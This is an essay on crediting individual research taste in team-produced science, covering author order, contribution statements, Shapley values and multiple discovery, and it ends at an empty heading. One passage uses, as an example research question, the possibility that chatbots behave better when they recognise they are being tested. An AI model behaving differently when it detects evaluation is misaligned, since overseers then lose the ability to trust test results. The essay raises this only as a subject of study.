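# Attributing research taste to individuals when teams and labs produce the work

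## What is research taste, and why does teamwork make it hard to trace?

Research taste is good judgment in the open-ended decisions of research, such as which problem to pick, which experiment to run, and which odd results to pursue. No procedure gives the right answers in advance, and nobody can check that a question deserves two years of work the way they can check a proof or test code. Researchers still tend to believe that some colleagues make these decisions much better than others, and some funders award money based on that belief. But most research now comes from teams, so the evidence for one person's judgment is usually a result that several people produced.

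Research taste has no official definition. Robertson (2025), in a one-line entry on the forum LessWrong titled *Research Taste*, describes it as an intuition that leads researchers to productive lines of inquiry. *TastyBench*, an early attempt to measure taste in AI models, gives a fuller definition, following Chris Olah and Neel Nanda, two researchers who study the inner workings of such models. It defines taste as the intuitions and judgment behind a researcher's open-ended decisions, at every stage of a project, when the way to the right answer is not obvious.

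Research taste covers much more than the choice of topic. *TastyBench* divides it into strategic and tactical taste. Strategic taste concerns what to work on: choosing a problem that matters, and noticing when an anomaly deserves a closer look. Tactical taste concerns how to work on it: designing an experiment that distinguishes rival hypotheses, and interpreting ambiguous results.

Alignment research, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, calls for both. A group with money for one year might have to choose between training a chatbot to refuse more harmful requests and finding out whether chatbots behave better when they can tell that someone is testing them. That choice is a strategic decision. If the group studies testing and finds that the chatbot does behave better in tests, the chatbot may recognise the tests, or the test requests may be milder than real ones. The group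 then faces two tactical decisions. Someone has to think of a comparison that separates these explanations, such as rewriting the same requests to look like ordinary use, and someone has to decide whether the small gap that remains means anything.

Some people use the phrase for only one of these abilities. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro*, which presents a test of AI models on biological data analysis, uses "research taste" only for chains of judgment calls within an analysis, which is nearly all tactical. It is unknown whether people who have one ability tend to have the other, and *TastyBench* lists this among the open questions. So when a senior researcher picks the problems and junior colleagues design the experiments, each person's record is little evidence of how well they would do the other's job.

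### Betting on a person

Most grants pay for a project described in advance. Person-based funding, such as the Howard Hughes Medical Institute provides in American biomedicine, supports a researcher and lets them choose their projects. Reviewers can check a project plan for faults, but a funder who backs a person is paying for work that has not been planned yet, possibly in a subject that does not exist yet. Such a grant makes sense only if the researcher will choose better projects than the other people the money could have supported, or than a review panel would have chosen. The funder is therefore assuming that the individual has a fairly durable quality that leads to better choices.

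Anthropic, an AI company, notes in its writing on alignment research that some proposals are much more important or tractable than others, and that a poor initial direction can waste substantial time and resources. A funder can therefore gain by choosing people with good research taste, but how much depends on how widely people differ in it.

The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, estimates how much research taste varies among people, to help predict what happens once AI systems take over choosing experiments. It treats taste as the value a researcher gets from each experiment, and multiplies this by the number of experiments to get total research effort. It sets the median researcher's taste at 1 and that of a researcher at the 99.9th percentile at 3.7, so the top researcher would learn as much from 100 experiments as the median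 one would from 370.

The model also assumes that taste follows a lognormal distribution, so each step of one standard deviation multiplies taste by the same factor, 3.7 to the power of 1/3.1, or roughly 1.5. Someone better than about 84% of colleagues would have 1.5 times the median taste, and someone better than about 98% would have 2.3 times. If this is right, a funder gains something by picking a good researcher over an average one and a lot more by picking an exceptional one.

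The figure of 3.7 was Lifland's median estimate. In the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), Lifland raised it to 4. Kokotajlo's estimate was also about 4, and their colleague Brendan Halstead's was 4.35. An evaluation by P-Zero Research, unpublished at the time, influenced both Lifland's change and Halstead's estimate.

The numbers are fairly consistent, but very little evidence supports them. The modellers had a survey of 12 people about AI research in general, not alignment specifically, and they advise taking it with "a huge grain of salt". They used it to check that the factor per standard deviation stays roughly constant toward the top of the range. They also say that only some of the model's parameters are based on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

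Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) describe an earlier and even smaller survey in *Takeoff Forecast*. They asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person there, rather than as good as the median. The median answer was 6.25 times, of which a factor of 3.25 came from better selection of experiments. Before seeing the answers, the forecasters had guessed 4.

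Small samples are the obvious weakness here, but I would not expect a bigger survey of the same kind to settle the matter.

The respondents knew their colleagues' taste mostly through work those colleagues had done with others. Their answers may therefore reflect who got credit for that work as much as whose judgment shaped it.

A reader of the 2025 model raised a different objection. In the model, a company's overall taste is the average across its researchers. The reader argued that the best researchers should count for more than their share of the headcount because they can set directions for everyone else. The modellers agreed that the average was too crude and said they had meant to change it but ran out of time. If the reader is right, the value of one person's taste depends partly on the team, because it depends on how many colleagues act on that taste.

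### Three questions about a joint result

In a hypothetical case, five people publish a paper showing that a popular safety test gives false reassurance. An engineer built the software and ran nearly all the experiments. A doctoral student noticed the crucial pattern in a batch of results that the others wanted to throw away. The head of the group chose the topic and had spent years hiring people who like to argue about strange results.

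The engineer did most of the work, if work means hours and code. The student and the head of the group can both claim to have made the decisive choices, and it is not obvious how to weigh one claim against the other. The paper offers little evidence about who would choose well again with other colleagues. The student may have a gift for spotting anomalies, may have been lucky once, or may have spoken up only because this particular group welcomed it. The head of the group may have excellent judgment about problems, or may pick mediocre problems and depend on students to rescue them.

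People easily confuse these questions. The engineer's labour and the student's observation are both contributions, things a person did or decided, and a careful enough record of the project could in principle establish them. Whether someone would choose well again is a prediction, and even a perfect record of one project would not settle it. A person-based funder needs that prediction, but much of the most readily available evidence, such as names on papers, mainly concerns who took part.

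### The move to teams

The problem is more pressing now that most researchers work in teams. The standard evidence for this shift is *The Increasing Dominance of Teams in Production of Knowledge* (2007), in which Stefan Wuchty, Benjamin Jones and Brian Uzzi examined 19.9 million papers and 2.1 million patents. In science and engineering, the average paper had 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 in 2000. In the social sciences, the share of papers with more than one author rose from 17.5% to 51.5% over the same period. Only the arts and humanities still had a single author on the vast majority of papers.

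Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi also found that team papers attracted more citations than solo papers and that this advantage had grown. By the end of the period they studied, a team paper in science and engineering was 6.3 times as likely as a solo paper to receive at least 1,000 citations. So famous results, which a funder would naturally look at first, are especially likely to be joint work.

Later figures show the same trend. Yang, Pei and Wu (2025), in *Writing Patterns Reveal a Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams*, collect earlier studies and report that solo authorship fell from over 80% in the 1960s to 50% in sociology, 26% in economics and 7% in computer science by the 2010s. They give the starting figure for all disciplines, which is hard to believe. If four in five science and engineering papers had a single author, the rest would have needed five or six authors on average to produce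 the overall average of 1.9 that Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi found for 1955. The 80% fits the social sciences much better. The computer science figure matters most for alignment, since much alignment research is published in that field, and a funder who looked only at solo papers there would have very few to read. Yang and colleagues also mention very large teams, such as the 2,800 researchers who mapped the human genome and the 3,500 who detected gravitational waves.

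Jones offered an influential explanation for this in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009). Each generation of researchers inherits more knowledge than the last, so newcomers have more to learn before they can make discoveries. They can respond by studying for longer or by mastering a narrower area. The narrower their expertise, the more they need collaborators who know the rest. Jones therefore predicted that, over time, inventors would be older when they made their first invention, specialise more and work in larger teams, and found all three trends in patent data.

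Other explanations for the growth of teams include cheaper communication and problems that cut across disciplines, and which explanation is right affects how hard taste is to trace. If teams grew mainly because communication got cheaper, one person might still be making all the important decisions while more people carry them out. If Jones is right, the decisions tend to be spread across the team, because no member knows enough to make all of them. A biologist may see that a question is important while only the statistician can see that the available data will never answer it, so a good choice of problem can't be credited to either of them alone.

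### The same people in small and large teams

Large and small teams also tend to produce different kinds of work. *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019) analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014 to distinguish work that opens a new direction from work that extends an existing one. Citation counts alone cannot make this distinction.

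Their measure looks at what later papers cite. Take one paper and the references in it. Some later papers cite the paper and ignore its references (call their number *nᵢ*), some cite both (*nⱼ*), and some cite only the references (*nₖ*). The disruption score is

D = (nᵢ − nⱼ) / (nᵢ + nⱼ + nₖ).

A score near 1 means that the paper has eclipsed the work it built on, and a score near −1 means that later researchers treat it as a continuation of that work. A well-known paper that introduced a model of self-organised criticality, a theory in physics, scores 0.86. The paper reporting the experimental realisation of Bose–Einstein condensation, a state of matter predicted decades earlier, scores −0.58, although it received a similar number of citations and contributed to a Nobel Prize. A low score is not a sign of bad taste, because deciding to test an old prediction can be an excellent choice.

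Papers become steadily less disruptive as teams grow. About 8.6% of solo papers rank among the most disruptive 5%, compared with 1.4% of papers with ten authors. Ten-person teams are 50% more likely than the baseline to produce a paper in the top 5% by citations. Small teams draw more on older and less popular work, and their own work tends to be recognized later, so a funder who relies on recent citations will tend to miss it.

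Wu and colleagues tested whether the decline occurs only because bold researchers prefer small teams. They compared each author's papers with the same author's other papers, controlling for topic and year of publication. The decline remained, and they conclude that most of the difference arises as the same people move between smaller and larger teams. This makes it harder to infer taste from a publication list, because two researchers with equally good judgment could have very different records if one worked in a group of three and the other in a group of thirty.

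The comparison does not quite show that joining a large team makes a person's work less disruptive. It holds the author constant but not the idea, and a researcher with a strange idea may keep the team small on purpose, which is itself an exercise of taste. The comparison also does not show that individuals are interchangeable. Accounting for who the authors were greatly improved the statistical model's fit, but this does not establish that personal differences are large. The data contain about 96 million author-and-paper records for 38 million scholars, an average of two or three papers each, and with so few papers per person the fit would improve considerably even if the differences were mostly chance.

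The pattern held in 90% of disciplines, and the consistent exceptions were engineering and computer science. Wu and colleagues note that researchers in those fields publish mainly at conferences, while the study's database of papers covers only journals. The pattern may also hold in computer science, where much alignment research appears, but the study's data on papers cannot show that it does.

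## What would it mean for one person's judgment to have driven a result?

Suppose that A, B and C produce a result worth 100 units of value. A picks the question, and B and C build the experiment and test the idea. Suppose also, unrealistically, that someone knows what every smaller team would have achieved. A alone would have produced something worth 10, perhaps a short essay on why the question matters. B or C alone would have produced nothing. A working with either B or C would have reached 60. B and C without A would have picked a duller question and reached 20.

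Together, the three are worth far more than 10, the sum of what each could do alone. This property, called complementarity, makes the credit hard to divide, and economists try to estimate it from data on real teams.

The most direct approach is to measure a person's counterfactual contribution, which is the value of the result minus the value it would have had without them. Suppose A, B and C produce a result worth 100. B and C would have reached 20 without A, so A's counterfactual contribution is 80. A and C would have reached 60 without B, and A and B would have reached 60 without C, so B's and C's contributions are 40 each.

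These figures add up to 160, for a result worth 100, because a gain that requires two people would be lost without either of them and so is counted once for each. This is harmless when estimating what would have been lost without A. But if A, B and C all apply for grants, a funder who adds up their records will overstate what they achieved together.

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, avoids the double counting. If the three joined the project one at a time, each could be credited with the value they added on joining. That value depends on the order, because B adds 50 when joining A but nothing when arriving first. Each person's Shapley value is therefore the average of what they add across all six possible orders.

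| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 10 | 50 | 40 |
| A, C, B | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| B, A, C | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| B, C, A | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| C, A, B | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Average | 50 | 25 | 25 |

Every row adds up to 100, so the averages do too. For a team of n people, the Shapley value of person i is

φᵢ = Σ [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

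where the sum covers every group S that leaves out i, s is the size of the group and v is the value it would produce. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

The essayist Nuño Sempere brought the idea to many people in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Sempere (2019) explains in *Shapley values* that the Shapley value is the only division with four properties. The shares add up to the total. People who would add the same to every group get the same share. Someone who would add nothing to any group gets nothing. If a project has two parts, a person's share of the whole is the sum of their shares of the parts. The rule about people who add nothing does not follow from the other three, though Sempere suggests it might, because an equal split of 33.3 each satisfies those three and would still give a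 share to someone who added nothing.

A's 80 is what would have been lost without A, and A's 50 is a fair share of what the team made. Neither number measures A's judgment, because both calculations remove the whole person, including A's labour, contacts and effect on B and C's morale. To isolate the judgment, one would have to keep A on the team and change only the decision. If A had worked just as hard on an ordinary question and the team had reached 65 instead of 100, the choice of question would account for 35 of A's 80, and A's other contributions for the remaining 45.

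In practice, nobody has these numbers. Three people can form seven different teams, counting each person alone, and only one of the seven did the project, so the values for the other six are guesses. Ten people can form 1,023 teams, and thirty can form more than a billion. Sempere warns that exact Shapley values become impractical to compute for large groups, but a funder would lack the evidence to calculate them even for much smaller groups.

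### If someone else would have had the idea

A's 80 also depends on the assumption that nobody would have stepped in. Suppose instead that without A, another researcher, D, would have given B and C a direction worth 90. A's counterfactual contribution falls from 80 to 10, even though A did the same things and the result is just as good. A has become more replaceable, meaning that others would have supplied most of what A supplied.

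The 10 is closer to what people mean by research taste than the 80, because it compares A's choice with another competent choice. But it depends as much on D as on A. If D's direction had been worth only 30, A's contribution would have been 70. Sempere gives the example of Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus at roughly the same time. Either would have done it without the other, so each has a counterfactual contribution of zero, but that doesn't mean a funder should have turned both of them down.

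The Shapley value gives Newton and Leibniz half each, which seems more sensible, but it can also credit people who did no work. We can add a fourth player, D, to the example. D does as well as A alone or with one partner, reaches 90 with both B and C, and adds nothing to any team that already has A. Averaging over the 24 possible orders gives B and C 30 each, A 21.7 and D 18.3. D never worked on the project but gets almost as much as A, who chose its direction. Similarly, in Sempere's example, three equally good applicants, who would otherwise be idle, apply for one job. If the job produces 100, the organisation gets 75 and each applicant gets 8.3, including the two it turns away. A's share therefore depends on who is included in the calculation, which no formula determines.

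The sociologist Robert Merton thought that if one person hadn't made a discovery, someone else almost always would have. His 1961 paper, "Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery", distinguished discoveries that only one person made from those that several people made independently. It proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). One of the examples was Henry Cavendish, many of whose discoveries remained unknown after his death and which other people later made again. This is unusually good evidence because other scientists had to work without Cavendish's results.

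Merton (1963) argued in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that discoveries become virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough researchers are paying attention to the problem. Sociologists had by then been collecting cases of multiple discovery for decades, and a 1922 list had about 150. A more recent case comes from alignment research, where two groups working in parallel in 2023 used sparse autoencoders to find interpretable features inside language models.

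Merton regarded even discoveries made only once as multiples that somebody's publication had cut short. In the historian John Hedley Brooke's summary, if Darwin had not got there first, someone else would have. This is hard to test, since others usually stop pursuing a discovery once it is published. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) quotes Merton himself calling the hypothesis "apparently incorrigible", but suggests that historians of mathematics can still study particular theorems and the clever people who found them.

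In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) tried to test Merton on a large scale using the disruption score from Wu, Wang and Evans. They argue that a highly disruptive paper displaces its most-cited reference. From more than 40 million articles, they selected 12,564 that were both disruptive and highly cited, and grouped those that displaced the same work as versions of one discovery. They conclude that breakthroughs come in multiples. But the number of versions per discovery does not follow the Poisson distribution that Merton's model predicts, which would arise if rediscoveries happened independently at one average rate. A few discoveries have far more versions than that. If they are right, an average rate of rediscovery is a poor guide to whether anyone would have replaced A on a particular project.

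I doubt that the method can show how replaceable individuals are. Li and colleagues report that disruptive papers share a field with the work they displace 62% of the time, against 1.5% by chance, and they take this as evidence that the two address the same problem. But sharing a field, such as molecular biology, is much weaker than answering the same question. The papers may not be independent either. Li and colleagues say, for example, that Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling proposed the double helix independently of Watson and Crick, but the philosopher Joshua Habgood-Coote, in *What's the Point of Authors?*, describes Franklin's work as having led to the Watson and Crick paper. If so, she contributed to their discovery rather than making it independently.

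Even if Merton was right, D might have reached the result three years later, in which case A's contribution was to make it available three years sooner. Merton did not think everyone was equally good at research. The website Edge quotes his remark that a genius is "merely an efficient source of insight". Someone who repeatedly reaches important results a little before everyone else could be an excellent person to fund, even though others would eventually have found each of those results.

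### Can a decision belong to nobody?

The example so far assumes that A picked the question. Some sociologists and philosophers doubt that large scientific projects have anyone in A's position.

The sociologist Karin Knorr-Cetina is best known for making this case about particle physics in the 1999 book *Epistemic Cultures*. Knorr-Cetina's earlier article, *How Superorganisms Change*, draws on fieldwork that began in 1987 at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, where experiments could last up to twenty years. It describes "the erasure of the individual epistemic subject", meaning that the collaboration comes to know things that no member knows alone. Physicists constantly report to one another on their equipment, data and calculations. As the reports accumulate, one course of action comes to look obvious or unavoidable, so nobody has to choose it. By the time a decision reaches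 a meeting's agenda, the group has often settled it and only needs to approve it.

The philosophers Bryce Huebner, Kukla and Eric Winsberg reach a similar conclusion by a different route. They study what they call radically collaborative research, such as multi-site medical trials and climate modeling, in which specialists at many institutions each do a part and nobody has a view of the whole. Habgood-Coote explains their argument through a contrasting case, the mathematical tables of Gaspard de Prony, who employed political refugees and out-of-work hairdressers to do huge numbers of additions and subtractions. On their view Prony was still the author, because he controlled the method and could defend or correct the results. Nobody can do this in radically collaborative research, so they conclude that it has no author. Kukla had already argued in *Author TBD* (2012) that such research in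 medicine is in an important sense unauthored.

Habgood-Coote thinks they are "half right": nobody can vouch for the whole of such a project, but everyone who worked on it can still receive credit for their part. The argument has a further gap when applied to research taste, because someone can make a decisive choice without being able to vouch for everything that follows from it, as when A picks a good question without understanding B's code.

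Knorr-Cetina's argument is the more serious challenge, because it is about decisions themselves. Yet one can often trace particular decisions to particular people even in a huge collaboration, and some of the best evidence for this is in Knorr-Cetina's own article. In 1989, the physicist in charge of online operations worried that the ageing computer recording the experiment's data might not survive the next run, and asked the manufacturer for statistics on how the reliability of such machines declines with age. Knorr-Cetina tells the story to show how physicists avoid a difficult decision by breaking it into smaller questions, but it also shows one person using tactical taste to notice a problem and work out what evidence would help.

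In particle physics, individuals are most visible when a new experiment is forming, which is also when the field makes its most important choices about technology and physics. Knorr-Cetina reports that outspoken individuals emerge at this stage, and mentions that Samuel Ting initiated the L3 experiment at CERN. But a group's detector design may lose because the group lacks the people and money for the simulations that would show its merits, so the winners do not necessarily have the best judgment.

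Other writers also resist the idea of a collective mind. Merton, although he emphasized social forces, thought it evident that only individuals, not groups, have imaginative ideas. *The subject of knowledge in collaborative science* objects that positing a collective knower is a large commitment with little clear benefit, though it also rejects accounts in which nobody knows anything. Universities still award doctorates to individual particle physicists, even though thousands of them share apparatus, data and authorship. In *Constructing 'Doable' Dissertations in Collaborative Research*, Sorgner studies how they carve individual dissertations out of the common work. But an institution that demands individual contributions may lead people to draw boundaries that the work itself did not have.

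In the case of A, B and C, if A proposed the question and the others agreed to pursue it, then A made the decision. This is true even though the decision's value depended on all three, since the question would have been worth only 10 without B and C.

But suppose the question took shape over a month. B mentioned a strange measurement, C doubted the usual explanation, and A asked what would account for both and wrote the question down. The values could still be 20 without A, 60 without B, and 100 with everyone. They depend on who took part, so the 80 and the 50 would be the same whether A had the idea alone or wrote down what all three had worked out together. Only a record of that month could distinguish these cases, and it might show that no one person picked the question. Knorr-Cetina's account is therefore plausible for some decisions, in small teams as well as at CERN, but we can't tell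 which ones from the size of a project.

### Credit for the past and bets on the future

Even a record proving that A alone chose the question would establish only who deserves credit for the choice. The funder would still not know whether A will choose well again.

One reason is luck. Suppose one researcher in ten has excellent taste and picks a direction as good as A's half the time, while the others do so one time in ten. If 1,000 researchers each choose once, the 100 with excellent taste will have about 50 successes and the other 900 will have about 90. Someone with one success therefore has a 50 in 140 chance, or about 36%, of having excellent taste. That is much higher than the original 10%, but the funder would still be wrong more often than right in concluding that A has excellent taste.

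A funder who ranked people by their past counterfactual contributions would also overlook how the next project will differ from the last. A's choice was worth so much because B and C could carry it out, and A working alone would produce only 10. B may have better judgment than A but never have had the chance to choose. How replaceable A is can also change. A's counterfactual contribution may have been only 10 in a crowded field, but the same quality of judgment could be worth 80 in a neglected field with no D to replace A.

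The difference between judging the past and choosing for the future also matters in the effective altruism debate about Shapley values. Sempere recommends them for making decisions as well as for dividing credit. In one example, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can fund a joint project that costs $2,000 and is worth 15, or each can fund a separate project worth 10. If both support the joint project, each has a counterfactual contribution of 15, compared with 10 for a separate project. People who try to maximise their counterfactual contribution could therefore choose the joint project and produce 15 in total instead of 20. Their Shapley values are 7.5 each for the joint project and 10 each for the separate ones, so maximising those would lead them to choose the separate projects.

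The example is a weaker objection to counterfactual reasoning than it looks. If Alice expects Bob to pay for a separate project, her money would achieve nothing in the joint one, so counterfactual reasoning also leads her to the separate project. It misleads them only if each expects the other to choose the joint project.

Critics also reversed the example. Suppose Bob has already paid his half of the joint project and cannot get it back. Alice can now add 15 by completing it or 10 by going elsewhere. If she compared Shapley values, 7.5 for the joint project and 10 for going elsewhere, she would choose the less useful option. One remedy is to treat others' irrevocable actions as given and calculate Shapley values only among people who are still deciding. Alice is the only one left, so her Shapley value then equals her counterfactual contribution.

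*Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* goes further than Sempere in supporting the Shapley value, calling it indisputably the correct way to think about counterfactual value when people cooperate. A critic replied that it may help to judge track records or reward past work, but does not directly help anyone decide what to fund. This seems right to me, and a person-based funder has to both judge track records and decide what to fund. When comparing records, the funder has reason to prefer shares that add up to 100 because they prevent double counting, as *Shapley values an introductory example* points out. If A, B and C all apply, they can't together claim credit for 160.

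A funder deciding whom to support has to ask what would happen without the grant. In another of the critics' examples, a donor with $5,000 can support a programme that saves three lives, which someone else is 99.9% certain to fund anyway, or one that saves a single life and has no other prospect of funding. A simple Shapley calculation credits each of the first programme's two donors with 1.5 lives, and so favours that programme even though the donation will almost certainly make no difference there. A funder of researchers has the same problem when the most impressive applicant already has several other offers and a slightly less impressive one will leave research without the grant.

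## What do author lists and contribution statements show?

A funder comparing applicants usually starts with their publication lists. The order of names on a joint paper can hint at who did what, and many journals also publish a contribution statement, which lists each author's tasks. Both mainly record labour, so a funder who cares about research taste has to work out how much they also reveal about decisions.

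### The order of names

In computer science, the first author typically leads the work and the last author is often the senior adviser. Economists usually list names alphabetically, so first place on an economics paper may reflect only the author's surname. According to *And the credit goes to …*, a study of authorship in the social sciences, finance and political science usually do the same, while psychologists order names by contribution. Some teams depart from their field's custom. In the international survey behind *Perceptions of Scholars in the Field of Economics on Co-Authorship Associations*, about 74% of economists had ordered names by contribution on at least some of their papers.

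Where the order does follow contribution, the differences between positions are large. Donner and Vincent-Lamarre (2025), in *Almost Always Unequal*, analysed 46,910 estimates by applicants to two Canadian fellowship programmes, who had to state what percentage of the work they had done on each of their papers. On papers with two authors, first authors claimed 79% on average and second authors 49%. These add up to 128%, and Donner and Vincent-Lamarre attribute the excess to people's tendency to overrate their own share of teamwork. When they scaled the claims for three-author papers to total 100%, the first author had 50%, the second 26% and the third 24%. On papers with four or more authors, last authors claimed more than the people just before them.

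That last result is weaker evidence about senior researchers than it looks. The applicants were prospective doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, so few of them can have been listed last because they ran the laboratory. The form also asked about the amount of work, so someone who contributed one decisive idea and little else would have had to enter a small number.

Logan, Bean and Myers (2017), in *Author contributions to ecological publications*, asked more directly about ideas. They surveyed lead authors about 996 ecology papers, and 45% gave usable answers. Lead authors consistently reported that they had conceived the project, collected and analysed the data, and written the paper. The roles of middle and last authors varied widely. But only lead authors answered, and they may remember an adviser's suggestion as their own idea. The survey also offered a single option for conceiving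 "the ideas or experimental design", so a student who designed an experiment to answer somebody else's question would have chosen it too.

The person who had the idea for a project may be thanked in the acknowledgments rather than listed as an author. In *Intellectual contributions meriting authorship*, Patience, Galli and colleagues (2019) asked about 5,800 highly cited researchers how often various activities merit authorship, from 0 for almost never to 4 for almost always. Drafting the manuscript averaged 3.7 and interpreting results 3.6. Proposing ideas averaged 2.8, the same as responding to reviewers' comments.

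### The conceptualization role

Contribution statements should help here because they can separate ideas from labour. The most widely adopted format, the Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT), dates from 2015 and has 14 roles, such as software, supervision and funding acquisition. More than 40 publishers and journal families use it, according to The Transmitter's *At the credit crossroads*.

Conceptualization is the role closest to research taste. NISO, the American standards body that maintains the taxonomy, defines it in *Conceptualization* as "Ideas; formulation or evolution of overarching research goals and aims". The examples include identifying problems that warrant research, developing hypotheses, and refining the goals as the project goes on. This covers much of strategic taste, but tactical taste has no role of its own. A team could list the design of a clever experiment under conceptualization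 or methodology. In the hypothetical paper on a misleading safety test, the student who noticed the crucial pattern might be credited with "formal analysis", the same label as a colleague who ran the routine statistics.

A team can also give the role to any number of people. Dublin Core, a metadata standards organisation, notes that teams may specify whether someone's part was lead, equal or supporting, but this is optional. A funder still could not tell from the label "lead" whether the idea was good, or whether the rest of the team had to persuade its author to drop a worse one.

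In *Less Work, Less Respect* (Ivaniš, Hren and colleagues, 2011), 1,014 authors of papers submitted to the *Croatian Medical Journal* rated their own part in 11 kinds of work, using the journal's own form rather than CRediT. Of these, 918 (about 91%) reported some part in conceiving and designing the study. Most of them may have been telling the truth, since a single useful comment at a planning meeting counts as a part in the design. But a role that nine in ten authors claim is almost useless for identifying who chose the question. Authors also rated each kind of work as more important if they had done it themselves, so asking them whose contribution mattered most would not solve the problem.

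In 2017, Henry Sauermann and Carolin Haeussler compared contribution statements with author order on more than 12,000 articles and surveyed more than 6,000 corresponding authors, who handle a paper's correspondence with the journal. According to Georgia Tech's *Contribution statements and author order on research studies still leave readers guessing*, the statements described the types of work each person did but contained little about how important each task was to the project or how much of it each person did, especially when several people shared it. Researchers found the statements helpful for learning what skills each person brought, but still relied on author order to decide who deserved most of the credit.

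Author order is a poor substitute for contribution statements because the risk of error grows with team size, as the University of Passau's *Whose name comes first?* explains. Yet Haeussler also said that author order reflects some parts of a contribution's value that the statements miss. Some teams give the prominent positions to those who did the empirical work and others to those who supplied the concepts, so it makes sense to read author order and contribution statements together. A first author with a conceptualization role is a better candidate for having shaped the project than one with only software and data roles. A funder would still have to check this paper by paper because, as The Transmitter notes, no convenient tool adds up a person's roles over a career.

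### How the form changes the answers

Contribution statements are also answers to a questionnaire, and the *Croatian Medical Journal* has shown how much those answers depend on the questions. To count honorary authors, meaning people on the author list who have not done enough to qualify, the journal used the criteria of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors. At the time, these required an author to contribute to the design, the data or the analysis, to help write or revise the paper, and to approve the final version.

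*In the Eye of the Beholder* describes a randomised trial in which the journal sent three different forms to 1,462 authors of 332 manuscripts. The first form asked an open-ended question, the second listed 11 contributions to choose from, and the third also explained how many contributions each criterion required.

| Form | Authors who failed the criteria |
|---|---|
| Open-ended question | 54.7% |
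| List of 11 contributions | 62.8% |
| List with instructions | 18.7% |

The people who received instructions are very unlikely to have worked so much harder by chance. The instructions probably reminded some of them of things they had done and showed others which boxes to tick, and the trial cannot separate these effects. About 40% of the "honorary" authors met every criterion except final approval, so many of them had done real work. By these criteria, a researcher who chose an excellent question but never looked at the final draft would be an honorary author.

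In a second study, the journal had 201 corresponding authors complete the same form twice, each for their own manuscript. The two accounts of their own contributions differed in 69% of cases, but only 8 of the 201 authors changed their answers about conception and design. That is mildly reassuring, though answers can easily stay the same when almost everyone claims to have taken part in that work.

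Estimates of honorary authorship elsewhere vary just as much with the definition. In *Authorship decision-making in the field of orthopedic surgery and sports medicine*, 41.9% of respondents described a coauthor who had done only tasks that should not earn authorship under the guidelines, but only 14.7% thought their paper had an honorary author. The odds of having an honorary author, as defined by the guidelines, were about five times as high when a senior member was automatically included in the author list. Last place may therefore not indicate intellectual leadership, because some groups give it to people for their senior position.

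### Writing habits as evidence

Yang and colleagues tried to avoid relying on people's own accounts by looking at traces that writers leave in the text. Many scientists write in LaTeX, a typesetting system that lets them define macros, short commands that stand for longer ones. A physicist called Huber, for example, used the macro "ssm" to produce very small upright letters. People tend to carry macros from one paper to the next, so Yang and colleagues treat them as signatures.

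They began with 1.6 million LaTeX files from the preprint server arXiv and listed, for each author, every macro in their earlier papers, including joint ones. When a macro from someone's list appeared in a new joint paper, they attributed it to that person, splitting the credit if it was on several coauthors' lists. An author's share of the writing is the number of different macros attributed to them, divided by the total for the paper. In a 2012 paper by Huber and Lindner, they attributed 8 macros to Huber and 40 to Lindner, so Huber's share is 1/6 and Lindner's is 5/6. They estimated these shares for 583,817 scientists on 730,914 papers from 1991 to 2023.

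The example also shows a weakness, which is that someone who defines a macro for everything will appear to write more than a colleague who types everything out. Lindner's papers contained 195 different macros and Huber's only 26, so Lindner had far more to match. The 40 matching macros are about a fifth of Lindner's list, while the 8 are nearly a third of Huber's.

A second problem mainly affects senior researchers. Because the lists include joint papers, the list of a professor whose students type every manuscript will gradually fill with the students' macros. If a new student then starts from the group's old files, the professor gets credit for the student's writing, and the student gets none if they have no earlier papers. Yang and colleagues acknowledge a possible bias against junior authors with short histories. They assume that people adopt their collaborators' macros and keep using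 them. Lindner did take up "ssm" from Huber, but one case is little evidence of how often this happens.

They checked the method against 1,276 self-reported contributions in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and *PLOS ONE*. The precision was 0.88, meaning that the contribution statements also named 88% of the people they identified as writers. The recall was 0.69, so they found 69% of the writers named in the statements. The precision is hard to judge without knowing what share of all authors the statements name as writers, because picking authors at random would give a precision equal to that share. Yang and colleagues do not report it. If it were 80%, a precision of 0.88 would be a modest improvement on guessing.

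A better check would use direct records of who typed what, and they obtained some from Overleaf, an online LaTeX editor that logs changes. The logs covered only two papers, with 14 author records in total. The correlation with the macro estimates was 0.50, with a p-value of 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. With 14 records, the true correlation could plausibly be from about zero to 0.8. The macros may well be a useful guide to averages over hundreds of thousands of papers, but this is far too little evidence for using them to judge one applicant.

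On average, first authors focus more on technical sections, such as methods and results, and last authors more on conceptual ones, such as the introduction and discussion. The paper by Yang and colleagues that reports this pattern also fits it. According to its contribution statement, the last author, Lingfei Wu, led the conceptualization and writing, while the other two authors analysed the data.

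The finding concerns how each person's own writing divides among the sections, so it doesn't show that last authors write most of the introductions. Suppose the first author of a paper has 40 macros, 10 of them in the introduction, and the last author has 8, with 4 in the introduction. The last author has put half of their writing into the introduction and the first author only a quarter, yet the first author still wrote more of it. This could be common, since first authors contribute the most overall. Yang and colleagues also count the acknowledgments as a conceptual section, although writing them takes no research taste.

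### From writing to choosing

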